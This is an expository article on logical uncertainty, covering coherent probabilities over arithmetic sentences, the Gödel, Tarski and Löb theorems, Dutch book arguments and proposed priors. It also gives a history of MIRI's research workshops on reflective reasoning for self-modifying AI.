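# Assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and to statements about those probabilities

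## The question, the logic it rests on, and the workshops

Logical uncertainty is the uncertainty a reasoner has about a statement because it has not done the reasoning, even though its axioms may already settle the question. The usual example is a remote digit of π. The definition of π fixes the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, but nobody knows what it is. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that a person who has to guess will give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. That seems sensible, even though mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits appear equally often in π.

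Empirical uncertainty comes from a missing observation. A card player who does not know which card lies face down has to look, because thinking will not reveal it. Uncertainty about a mathematical statement can remain even when no observation is missing. Similarly, a programmer who has a program's source code and understands every line may still not know what the program will print, because running it would take too long.

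Mathematicians constantly hold beliefs of this sort. Yuan gives the example of whether a large number N is prime. Before anyone tries to divide it, a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 2,300 for a number of about a thousand digits. If someone then divides N by 2, 3 and 5 and finds a remainder each time, the probability rises to about 1 in 610 through arithmetic alone, without any new evidence from the world.

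Confidence in a famous conjecture can grow without direct evidence for it. The philosopher David Corfield, in a reply to Yuan, quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional spaces. Experts had no consensus on it until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that included it and gave evidence for the broader one. Experts then came to believe the Poincaré conjecture, though Thurston's evidence had no direct bearing on it.

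The rules of ordinary probability theory give probability 1 to whatever follows from statements that already have probability 1. A reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore give probability 1 to one value for a digit of π and 0 to the other nine, without having calculated anything. The idealisation that a reasoner already believes every logical consequence of its beliefs is called logical omniscience. The statistician Leonard Savage raised the digit of π as a difficulty for the theory of personal probability. To comply with the theory, a person who bets on the digit has to compute it, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the problem and called it entirely general, since it concerns logical consequence as such.

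Corfield adapts an example from the mathematician George Pólya to show what a reasoner gains by giving up omniscience. A student has worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that if the height is set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. The student already knew the area of a ring, and learns only that the formula agrees with it. A correct formula was certain to agree. Suppose there was also a 10% chance that the formula was wrong but happened to agree. The probability of agreement was then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and Bayes' theorem raises the student's confidence in the formula to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. Confidence rises only because the student had given agreement a probability below 1, which an omniscient reasoner could not have done.

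### Theories, proofs and models

We need a precise set of statements before we can ask which probabilities are reasonable for them, and a formal theory provides one. It consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, all explicit enough for a computer to check whether a given text is a proof. Peano arithmetic (PA) recurs throughout this subject. Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. Its axioms give the usual rules for these, together with induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

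Provability in a theory is different from truth in a model. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, in which all the axioms hold. Each sentence is either true or false in a given model. Kurt Gödel showed that a theory proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model of the theory. This result is his completeness theorem, which he proved before his more famous incompleteness theorems.

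The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form the standard model of PA, but PA has other models. To build one, we add to PA a new name, c, and the infinitely many axioms "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", and so on. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and c could name an ordinary number large enough to satisfy all of those. So no contradiction follows, and the enlarged theory has a model, in which c names an object larger than every ordinary number. Logicians call such models nonstandard.

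*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some statements in its language neither provable nor refutable. When the system is PA, such a statement is true in some models and false in others. The digit of π is the same in every model, because a finite calculation settles it and PA can reproduce that calculation. Somebody who is unsure about an open conjecture usually cannot tell whether more computation could settle it or the axioms leave it permanently open.

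Much of the later work depends on the logical form of a sentence. A Π1 sentence has the form "for all n, a checkable property holds", where a computer can check the property for any given n in finite time. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. One counterexample would refute such a sentence, and PA could verify the counterexample, so any Π1 sentence that PA cannot refute is true of the ordinary numbers. A Π2 sentence has the form "for all n there is an m such that a checkable property holds". The twin prime conjecture, that for every n there is a prime p above n such that p + 2 is also prime, is an example. No finite search can refute it, because if a search above n has found no pair so far, the next pair may lie further on.

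### Sentences about sentences

The language of arithmetic can refer only to numbers, so Gödel gave every sentence a number, called its code. One method assigns a number to each symbol and uses the numbers in a string as exponents of successive primes. A string whose symbols have the numbers 3, 1 and 5 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁵ = 75,000, and factorising 75,000 recovers the string. A proof is a list of sentences, and it gets a code in the same way. "The number x codes a proof of the sentence with code y" is then a checkable relation between two numbers, and PA can express it. Below, ⌜A⌝ stands for the code of the sentence A.

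Coding makes self-reference possible. The diagonal lemma states that for any property B(x) that the language can express, there is a sentence A for which the theory proves

A ↔ B(⌜A⌝),

where ↔ means "if and only if". So A is equivalent to the claim that A's own code has the property B. The construction is short:

1. Let d(n) be the code of the sentence that one gets by taking the formula with code n and putting the number n in place of its variable.
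2. Let C(x) be the formula B(d(x)), and let c be the code of C(x).
3. Let A be the sentence C(c). Written out, A is B(d(c)).
4. By the definition of d, the number d(c) is the code of C(c), and C(c) is A. So A is equivalent to B(⌜A⌝).

The same trick works in English. *Using the Gödel sentence to prove the incompleteness theorem*, a page from McGill University's mathematics department, builds such a sentence by substituting a phrase into itself. A shorter example, in the manner of the philosopher W. V. Quine, refers to itself without using a word like "this": "has property B when placed after its own quotation" has property B when placed after its own quotation.

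Alfred Tarski used the lemma in 1933 to show that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Suppose that some formula True(x) did define it, so that for every sentence A

True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A.

Apply the diagonal lemma to the property "not True(x)". The result is a liar sentence L, with

L ↔ not True(⌜L⌝).

But the supposed definition, with L in place of A, gives True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. Together these give L ↔ not L, a contradiction, so no such formula exists. Adding True as a new symbol, with the equivalence for each sentence as an axiom, does not help. The diagonal lemma also holds for the enlarged language, so the enlarged theory has its own liar sentence and is inconsistent.

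This argument does not apply to provability, because arithmetic can define a provable sentence as one for which some number codes a proof. The diagonal lemma then leads to a different limit, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list, and which contains enough arithmetic, cannot prove its own consistency. For PA, consistency is the Π1 sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1". Standard set theory proves that sentence, but PA does not. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* outline Gödel's argument, which starts from a sentence G that is equivalent to "PA does not prove G". If PA is consistent, PA does not prove G. PA can prove this implication, so if it proved its own consistency, it would prove that G has no proof, and therefore prove G. Because PA does not prove its own consistency, some models of PA contain a nonstandard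 number that counts, in that model, as the code of a proof of 0 = 1. No actual proof corresponds to that number.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, concerns a weaker kind of self-endorsement. It states that if PA proves "if PA proves A, then A", then PA proves A. For example, a mathematician who relies on PA will accept that if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true. But PA proves that conditional only if it also proves the conjecture itself.

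The theorem follows from Gödel's. If PA proves the conditional, then the theory formed by adding "not A" to PA as an axiom proves that PA does not prove A. This amounts to proving its own consistency, which no consistent theory can do. So the enlarged theory is inconsistent, which means that PA proves A.

### Two older ways past the liar

Tarski's solution was an infinite hierarchy of languages. The bottom language has no truth predicate, and each higher language has a predicate for truth in the language below it. The liar sentence cannot arise because no language has a truth predicate for its own sentences. But this also means nobody can make a claim about the truth of all their own statements. "Everything I assert is true" must be at a higher level than every statement it covers, so it cannot cover itself. Saul Kripke showed in 1975 that this hierarchy fits ordinary speech badly. If John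 Dean says that everything Richard Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same of Dean, each statement would have to be at a higher level than the other.

Kripke kept a single language and gave up the assumption that every sentence is true or false. He built up the truth predicate in stages. At first it applies to nothing, and sentences without it, such as "2 + 2 = 4", get their usual values. At the next stage "it is true that 2 + 2 = 4" becomes true, and the stages continue until one adds nothing new. The liar sentence, L, never gets a value, so it causes no contradiction. But in the version most often used, "L or not L" has no value either, so a reasoner has to give up some of the classical logic that everyday mathematics relies on. A speaker of the language also cannot truly say that the liar sentence is not true, although an outsider can see that it isn't.

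Degrees of belief allow another approach, which keeps classical logic and a single language and lets the reasoner be unsure of its own exact probabilities by an arbitrarily small margin. The workshops began with this idea.

### Why MIRI took up the problem

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, came to these theorems through a question about self-modifying AI. An AI system might rewrite its own code or design a successor. MIRI wanted to know how such a system could rewrite itself only when it had very high confidence that the new version would keep the desirable properties of the old. MIRI's *2013 in Review* calls this problem stable self-improvement.

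An agent in this position can read every line of its successor's code but cannot run that code in advance through every situation the successor will meet, so much of its uncertainty about the successor is logical. If the agent relies on proof, it will want to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents this when the successor reasons from the same axioms, a difficulty that MIRI's researchers named the Löbian obstacle. If the agent relies on probabilities instead, it needs to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. A version of the liar paradox then arises from a sentence equivalent to the claim that the agent's probability for that very sentence is below 1/2.

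Neither difficulty depends on what the agent's goals are or how it came to have them. This made it possible to ask logicians and mathematicians with no background in AI to work on the questions, and to hope that the work would produce theorems.

### The workshops

Until early 2013 MIRI was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and put most of its effort into outreach. The first workshop, on 11–18 November 2012, was an experiment with four people: Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. According to a MIRI newsletter (2013), the group kept proving that version after version of Christiano's idea would fail, until one looked as though it might work. That version became the draft paper "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". In its announcement, MIRI said the result seemed to be the first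 definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. It added that a similar approach might get around Löb's theorem, but that nobody had yet tried.

MIRI decided to run a series of workshops because that week had gone well. The *Research Workshops* page on MIRI's website records who attended each one and what resulted from it.

| Workshop | Participants | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
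| 1st, Berkeley, 11–18 November 2012 | Bárász, Christiano, Herreshoff, Yudkowsky | A way past Tarski's theorem for probabilities, by a fixed-point argument |
| 2nd, Berkeley, 3–24 April 2013 | The same four, with Stuart Armstrong, Andrew Critch, Daniel Dewey, Benya Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire, Jacob Steinhardt, Jessica Taylor, Qiaochu Yuan | An improved version of that result; a paper on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code; progress on one of Fallenstein's approaches to the Löbian obstacle |
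| 3rd, Berkeley, 8–14 July 2013 | Critch, Abram Demski, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, Jonathan Lee, Will Sawin, Yuan, Yudkowsky | A proof that learning all true Π1 sentences can force some true Π2 sentences towards probability 0 |
| 4th, Berkeley, 7–13 September 2013 | Christiano, Wei Dai, Gary Drescher, Kenny Easwaran, Cameron Freer, LaVictoire, Ilya Shpitser, Vladimir Slepnev, Nisan Stiennon, Andreas Stuhlmüller, Yudkowsky | Some progress in decision theory, and new toy problems |
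| 5th, Oxford, 23–29 November 2013 | Armstrong, Bárász, Catrin Campbell-Moore, Dewey, Fallenstein, Jacob Hilton, Ramana Kumar, Jan Leike, Bas Steunebrink, Gregory Wheeler, Yudkowsky | Work on priors and reflective agents that fed into the December meeting |
| 6th, Berkeley, 14–20 December 2013 | Nate Ackerman, John Baez, Christiano, Fallenstein, Freer, Jeremy Hahn, Wojtek Moczydlowski, Michele Reilly, Sawin, Nate Soares, Stiennon, Wheeler, Yudkowsky | Seven short technical reports |
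| 7th, Berkeley, 3–11 May 2014 | Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire, Soares, Stiennon, Yuan, Yudkowsky | A technical report, from a meeting on decision theory and on agents that build successors |
| 1st introductory workshop on logical uncertainty, Berkeley, 29–31 May 2015 | Sarah Constantin, Fallenstein, Hilton, Vanessa Kosoy, Janos Kramar, LaVictoire, Shivaram Lingamneni, Quinn Maurmann, Soares, Charlie Steiner, Yudkowsky | New projects, written up as online posts |
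| 2nd introductory workshop on logical uncertainty, Berkeley, 7–9 August 2015 | Pedro Carvalho, Adele Dewey-Lopez, Fallenstein, John Fox, Robert Krzyzanowski, LaVictoire, Reilly, Soares, Nathaniel Thomas, Michael Westmoreland, Yudkowsky | A post on what logical coherence is for |

Another version of MIRI's *Research Workshops* gets the April 2013 entry wrong. It numbers the April meeting as the 3rd, lists the eight participants of the July meeting, and omits the November 2012 meeting. MIRI's announcement at the time called the April meeting the 2nd and named twelve people for it. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Luke Muehlhauser also wrote of a second workshop, with Yudkowsky and 11 visiting researchers. MIRI's notice for the July meeting called it the 3rd and listed the eight names that appear in the faulty entry.

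Five of the twelve participants stayed for all three weeks of the April workshop. MIRI used that workshop to find out quickly which problems were tractable and who could make progress on them, and later judged that the July workshop had produced less progress per day. It counted 35 different researchers across the five workshops of 2013. Fifteen had a doctorate, and three were assistant professors or higher. The review describes the shortage of senior researchers as a weakness, because more senior people would have known more of the related results and had more practice writing for peer review.

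Earlier workshop results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so the participants wrote up these seven reports quickly, during the meeting and in the days just after it, according to Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013). MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists them. Hahn's is about scientific induction over mathematical statements, and several of the others, by Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares, belong to the work on agents and theories that justify trust in their successors. The reports are working papers and should be read as such.

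Between May and August 2015, MIRI instead held six introductory weekends for researchers from other backgrounds: two on logical uncertainty, three on decision theory and one on how an agent can reason about agents more capable than itself. The older series resumed in August 2016 with its eighth workshop. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor attended, and a month later the five of them published the paper on logical induction that Yuan's piece introduces.

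## The rules a probability over sentences must obey

A probability function P gives every sentence of a formal language a number between 0 and 1. That alone excludes very little. P could give 0.9 to a sentence and 0.9 to its negation, or one value to "A and B" and another to "B and A". Yuan lists three rules that prevent this:

- The tautology rule: P(φ) = 1 if logic alone proves φ, as it proves "A or not A".
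- The equivalence rule: P(φ) = P(ψ) if logic alone proves that φ and ψ are equivalent.
- The splitting rule: P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for any φ and ψ.

A probability function that obeys these rules is called coherent. These rules imply the more familiar laws of probability. If φ is a tautology, the splitting rule becomes P(ψ) + P(not ψ) = 1. If φ and ψ cannot both be true, splitting the sentence "φ or ψ" by φ gives P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ). This is the usual addition law, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*.

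### Coherent probabilities come from random models

If a lottery draws a model at random, and P(φ) is the chance that φ is true in that model, then P is coherent. This is because a tautology is true in every model, equivalent sentences are true in the same models, and the models where φ is true divide into those where ψ is also true and those where ψ is false. Conversely, every coherent P comes from some lottery over models, a theorem Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman, who published it in 1964. If P gives probability 1 to all the axioms of a theory, the lottery draws only models of that theory.

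The converse is harder to prove, because the proof has to build a lottery from the numbers P(φ) alone, which it does by settling the sentences one at a time.

1. List all the sentences of the language as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. This is possible because each sentence is a finite string of symbols.
2. Accept φ₁ with probability P(φ₁), and otherwise accept its negation. At each later stage, let A be the conjunction of everything accepted so far. Accept the next sentence φ with the conditional probability P(φ | A) = P(A and φ)/P(A), and otherwise accept "not φ".
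3. The procedure never takes an option whose conditional probability is 0, so A always has a positive probability. A contradiction has probability 0, so A is never contradictory.
4. Let T be the whole infinite set of accepted sentences. It contains every sentence or its negation. A proof of a contradiction from T would use only finitely many sentences, and the procedure would have accepted all of them by some finite stage, which step 3 rules out. So T is consistent, and by Gödel's completeness theorem it has a model.
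5. Pick any sentence ψ and follow the number P(ψ | A) as A grows. When the procedure settles φ, the average of the new value is

   P(φ | A) · P(ψ | A and φ) + P(not φ | A) · P(ψ | A and not φ).

By the splitting rule this equals P(ψ | A), the old value. The values therefore form a martingale, a random sequence whose next value on average equals the present one, so the average at every stage is the starting value, P(ψ).
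6. Since ψ is in the list, the procedure eventually settles it. P(ψ | A) is then 1 if the procedure accepted ψ and 0 if it did not, so its average is the probability that the procedure accepts ψ. That average is still P(ψ), so the procedure accepts ψ with probability exactly P(ψ).

Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard result in measure theory, extends the probabilities of these finite runs of choices to a measure on the infinite sets T. Strictly, this is a measure on complete consistent theories rather than on models, but only the truth of sentences matters here, so two models that agree on every sentence can count as one. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) states Gaifman's result in this form.

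Suppose, for example, that P(φ) = 0.6, P(ψ) = 0.7 and P(φ and ψ) = 0.4. The procedure accepts φ with probability 0.6. If it accepts φ, it then accepts ψ with probability 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. If it rejects φ, it accepts ψ with probability (0.7 − 0.4)/0.4 = 0.75. Overall it accepts ψ with probability 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.7, which equals P(ψ).

The draft paper from the November 2012 workshop, downloadable from MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), relied on the same theorem but left out the equivalence rule. It included the tautology rule, the splitting rule, and a rule that contradictions get probability 0. Readers who tried to derive P(A and B) = P(B and A) from these rules found that they couldn't.

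The draft's rules do not imply that "A and B" and "B and A" have the same probability. The splitting rule only adds conjuncts at the end of a sentence, so it never connects a conjunction that starts with A to one that starts with B. A counterexample uses one coherent function for A and every sentence built from A by adding conjuncts at the end, and a different coherent function for all other sentences. This combination obeys all the draft's rules, but it can give "A and B" a probability of 0.5 and "B and A" a probability of 0.2.

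Readers found two repairs. One is to reverse the order in the last term of the splitting rule, making it P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(not ψ and φ), which implies the equivalence rule. The other, which is simpler, is to add the equivalence rule itself, as Yuan does. The rule about contradictions then becomes unnecessary. If φ is a contradiction, "φ and φ" and "φ and not φ" are both equivalent to φ, so splitting gives P(φ) = 2P(φ), and P(φ) must be 0. The restriction to numbers between 0 and 1 is still needed. If P and Q are coherent, 2P − Q obeys all three of Yuan's rules, but it gives a sentence a probability of −1 when P gives it 0 and Q gives it 1.

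### Why incoherent prices lose money

The classical argument for coherence, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, treats probabilities as betting prices. A ticket on φ pays 1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. P(φ) is the price at which the reasoner would either buy or sell that ticket. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the reasoner would accept individually at its own prices but that together guarantee it a loss.

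Suppose the reasoner's prices are 0.6 for φ, 0.7 for ψ and 0.2 for "φ and ψ". A bookie sells the reasoner a ticket on φ and a ticket on ψ for 1.3 in total, and buys a ticket on "φ and ψ" from it for 0.2. The reasoner has paid a net 1.1.

| φ | ψ | Reasoner collects on φ and ψ | Reasoner owes on the conjunction | Result, after the 1.1 paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 2 | 1 | −0.1 |
| true | false | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
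| false | true | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| false | false | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |

The reasoner loses at least 0.1 in every case. The conjunction's price was too low, because with the other two prices fixed, its lowest coherent price is 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3. The random procedure from the proof also fails at these prices, because after rejecting φ it would have to accept ψ with probability (0.7 − 0.2)/0.4 = 1.25.

Any breach of the rules lets a bookie arrange bets that lose the reasoner money in every model. For example, if a ticket on φ costs more than tickets on "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" together, the bookie can sell the reasoner the ticket on φ and buy the other two from it. The payoffs cancel in every model, and the bookie keeps the difference in price. Coherent prices prevent this because they come from a probability distribution over models. Any finite set of bets at those prices has an average gain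 of zero over that distribution, so it cannot lose money in every model.

### The price of coherence

Coherence implies logical omniscience. A coherent reasoner that is certain of the axioms of PA must also be certain of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π and of the output of every program that halts.

A coherent reasoner can be unsure of the digit only if it doubts the axioms needed to calculate it. Let A be the conjunction of those axioms. Since A implies the correct digit, the correct digit is at least as probable as A. A coherent reasoner that gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 1/10 must therefore give A a probability of at most 1/10, which means disbelieving elementary arithmetic.

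The Dutch book argument supports this conclusion as firmly as it supports the price of 0.3 in the example above. If a reasoner sells tickets on the correct digit at 0.1, anyone who has computed the digit can buy one and make a certain profit of 0.9. The reasoner loses in every model of PA, so by the argument's standard this is a sure loss. However, finding it requires calculating the digit, while a bookie can find the loss in the table by checking four cases. Yuan considers the demand much too strong for a reasoner that is not logically omniscient, and logical induction weakens it by counting only bookies with limited computing power.

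A coherent reasoner can still be uncertain about sentences that the axioms do not settle. For example, it can be certain of PA and give "PA is consistent" a probability of 0.5, by putting half the weight on models that contain a nonstandard "proof" of 0 = 1. If it later accepts that PA is consistent, it removes those models and rescales the weights of the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a coherent P as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach after thinking forever, when it has proved everything provable and refuted everything refutable.

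### Gaifman's condition on "for all" and "there is"

In that example the reasoner is certain, for each ordinary number n, that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, because PA can check each n. Yet it gives only 0.5 to the claim that no number does. Gaifman's condition forbids this. It requires that

P(there is an x such that ψ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) or ψ(1) or … or ψ(n)).

Equivalently, the probability of "for all x, ψ(x)" must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n + 1 instances all hold. In the example, every finite set of instances has probability 1, so the consistency of PA must also have probability 1.

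Gaifman's condition suits a setting where mathematics is fixed and the uncertainty is about the world. *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) uses a language with the symbols of arithmetic plus some empirical ones, such as a predicate H(n) for "the nth toss lands heads". Every possible world has the same ordinary natural numbers and arithmetic, and worlds differ only in the empirical facts. If the tosses are independent and each lands heads with probability p, the probability that k specified tosses all land heads and m other specified tosses all land tails is pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ. These values, together with Gaifman's condition, fix the probability of every sentence in the language, including "for every n there is a later toss that lands heads".

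Gaifman and Snir also showed that as a reasoner of this kind learns more and more of the basic empirical facts, its probability for any hypothesis tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds that it originally gave probability 0. Two reasoners that rule out the same things in advance will almost surely come to agree. Gaifman and Snir call this an "inner justification" because the reasoner's own starting probabilities determine which worlds count as exceptions.

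A hypothesis that starts with probability 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. Gaifman and Snir describe giving a consistent sentence probability 0 as a form of dogmatism. They found that a less dogmatic probability function has to be more complex, meaning that the arithmetical formula defining it needs more alternations of "for all" and "there is".

### Putnam's two conditions

The philosopher Hilary Putnam compared an inductive logic, a system for assigning degrees of confirmation to hypotheses, to the design of a learning machine. He wanted its language to be rich enough to express the hypotheses of science, and its probabilities to be accessible to somebody who wants to use them. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) take the first condition to require at least the language of arithmetic and take computability as the ideal for the second, and they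 show that the two conditions conflict.

Their first result concerns the probability functions of Gaifman and Snir. A function P is arithmetically definable if some formula of arithmetic picks out, for each sentence φ and each n, a rational number within 2⁻ⁿ of P(φ). This is a much weaker requirement than computability, since the formula can describe searches that no computer could finish. Mercier and colleagues prove that no Gaifman–Snir function meets even this requirement:

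1. Suppose that P is arithmetically definable. Then arithmetic can express the property "for every n, the nth approximation to the probability of the sentence with code x is within 2⁻ⁿ of 1". Call this property Certain(x). It holds of ⌜φ⌝ exactly when P(φ) = 1.
2. Let φ be a sentence of pure arithmetic. Every world has the same arithmetic, so φ is true in all of them or in none, and P(φ) is 1 if φ is true of the ordinary numbers and 0 if it is false.
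3. So for sentences of pure arithmetic, Certain(⌜φ⌝) holds exactly when φ is true. Arithmetic has then defined its own truth, which Tarski's theorem shows to be impossible.

Gaifman and Snir had made the same observation in a brief remark. They got around it by calling P definable if arithmetic can define its values on the simplest empirical sentences, such as "toss 3 lands heads and toss 5 does not", because those values determine all the others. By this standard, P for the coin is definable whenever the coin's bias is. Mercier and colleagues object that these simple sentences contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, so the definable part of P does not include the probabilities of the mathematical hypotheses that were the reason for choosing a rich language. The objection is even stronger for logical uncertainty, where the uncertainty is about arithmetic itself.

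The assumption responsible is that the domain is fixed, so that every world contains only the ordinary numbers. This alone forces Gaifman's condition, because in such worlds "there is an x such that ψ(x)" is true exactly when at least one of ψ(0), ψ(1), ... is true, and the measure of an infinite union is the limit of the measures of the unions of its first n sets.

Dropping the fixed domain while keeping Gaifman's condition does not help either. Suppose P is coherent, gives the axioms of PA probability 1, and may give weight to nonstandard models. PA proves or refutes every checkable instance ψ(n), so each has probability 1 or 0. By Gaifman's condition, "there is an x such that ψ(x)" then has probability 1 if some instance is true and 0 if none is. Taking negations gives the same result for "for all x", and repeating the argument covers sentences with any number of alternating quantifiers.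 P therefore gives every sentence of arithmetic probability 1 if it is true in the standard model and 0 if it is false, so a reasoner using P would already have to give Goldbach's conjecture its correct value.

The remaining option is to drop both assumptions and require only that theorems of PA get probability 1 and that, when PA proves two sentences incompatible, the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities. This is coherence relative to PA, and Mercier and colleagues regard it as the most natural weakening. Arithmetic can define coherent functions. One construction goes through all sentences in order, accepting a sentence's negation if PA and the sentences already accepted refute it, and accepting the sentence itself if they don't. The result is a complete consistent theory, and giving 1 to its members and 0 to everything else is coherent. That function is useless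 for learning, since evidence can never move a probability of 0 or 1. But a weighted average of several such functions, built from different starting assumptions about the empirical facts, is also coherent, and evidence can change its probabilities.

A computer can approach these values but cannot determine how close it is. It accepts a sentence provisionally, keeps searching for a refutation, and revises its choices when it finds one. Each sentence changes status only finitely many times, so the guesses converge, but no stage of the search guarantees that a given guess is final.

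If P is coherent relative to PA, no program can compute its values to arbitrary accuracy. A program that could would be able to go through the sentences in order and choose either each sentence or its negation. At each step, it would compute the probability of each option together with the sentences already chosen, with increasing accuracy, until one probability was clearly above 0, as at least one must be. These choices would form a complete, consistent extension of PA whose sentences a computer can list, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. No program can approach every value from below either, because subtracting a lower bound on P(not φ) from 1 gives an upper bound on P(φ), and the lower and upper bounds together would make P computable.

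Mercier and colleagues conclude that a probability function computable only in the limit is as useless to finite beings as one that arithmetic cannot define. They contrast it with large-sample statistics, where theorems give the rate at which an estimate improves. Their conclusion seems too harsh, because it leaves out how good the intermediate guesses are. But coherence does not constrain those guesses. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a program could give a theorem any value until it found the proof and still be coherent in the limit. Using such a program therefore requires further rules for the intermediate stages.

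### Older proposals for relaxing the rules

Philosophers had been looking for weaker rules since the 1960s. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) bases the rules on what is possible as far as a particular person knows, rather than on what is logically possible. For someone who has not calculated a digit of π, all ten values are possible in this sense, and a price of 0.1 on each breaks no rule. A bookie who has calculated the digit can still win money, but only by knowing something the person does not. Hacking gives up the principle that people know the consequences of what they know, so a person may know A and know that A implies B without knowing B. The rules then bind people only as far as they have reasoned, and do not require them to reason further.

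Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, keeps more of the standard theory. He wanted to explain how a scientist can gain confidence in a theory by discovering that it implies a fact already known, as the student in Pólya's example does with the formula for the cone. For each pair of sentences A and B, he adds a new basic sentence, "A implies B", and lets the reasoner be unsure of it. To give the new sentences some of their meaning, he requires that B have probability 1 given A and "A implies B". The reasoner can then treat the discovery of an implication as ordinary evidence.

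This gives up most of what "implies" means. A reasoner who obeys Garber's rules can be certain that A implies B and that B implies C, yet doubt that A implies C. The rules still require omniscience about "and", "or" and "not". A full truth table for 300 basic sentences has about 10⁹⁰ rows, so no real reasoner could comply by checking all of them. Howson (2017) argues in *Putting on the Garber style?* that such approaches cannot solve the problem of known evidence, and that classical Bayesian theory has a straightforward solution.

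As a possible way forward, Mercier and colleagues suggest a rule close to Garber's, under which a reasoner that has learned A, and has learned that A implies B, should be certain of B. They also mention measures over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that need not be consistent. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, finds impossible worlds unhelpful as an account of real mistakes. His example is a chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate two moves later. The player knew how every piece could move, and an explanation of the mistake would tell them nothing new. It is hard to describe an impossible situation that the player took to be possible, because any candidate would contradict one of the simple facts the player knew. Schwarz concludes that the player had the information but failed to access it and put it together in time. A theory of this failure would have to include how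 the player stores and retrieves information.

Gaifman returned to the problem in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). His reasoner assigns probabilities only to a limited collection of sentences relevant to the question, and those probabilities have to respect only the logical connections it can establish with the effort available. For the digit of π, the collection could consist of the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" and their combinations, with the single constraint that exactly one of the ten is true. Giving 1/10 to each of the ten sentences is coherent within that collection. Gaifman gives up having one probability function for the whole language. When the reasoner proves something new or turns to another question, the collection and its constraints change, and a probability that was acceptable before may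 no longer be.

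## Choosing a prior and updating it on proofs

Coherence allows many different starting assignments of probabilities, so anyone who builds a coherent reasoner has to choose one, called the prior, and a rule for changing it when the reasoner proves something. Two detailed proposals for a prior date from 2012. One draws sentences at random until they make up a complete theory. The other puts weight on chosen models, so that evidence can confirm general laws.

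### Drawing a theory at random

Ray Solomonoff had already devised a general-purpose prior for sequences of 0s and 1s. It gives each sequence the probability that a universal computer outputs it when running a program of random bits, which favours sequences that a short program can produce. One could number all sentences and apply this prior to the sequence of their truth values. But *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) points out that the prior does not encode that the bits stand for sentences, so even after it is updated on A being true, it still gives some probability to "not A".

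Demski's own prior builds the logic into the random process:

1. Fix a random grammar that writes sentences one symbol at a time. A long sentence needs many choices to come out right, so short sentences are more likely.
2. Draw a sentence. If it contradicts the sentences kept so far, discard it. Otherwise keep it.
3. Repeat step 2 forever. P(φ) is the chance that φ is eventually among the kept sentences.

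The grammar can produce any sentence, so the process eventually draws φ and keeps it unless it contradicts the sentences already kept. If it does, "not φ" follows from those sentences, and the process will eventually keep "not φ" instead. The kept sentences therefore form a complete, consistent theory, so P comes from a probability distribution over such theories and is coherent. Every consistent sentence also has a positive probability, because the process may draw it first.

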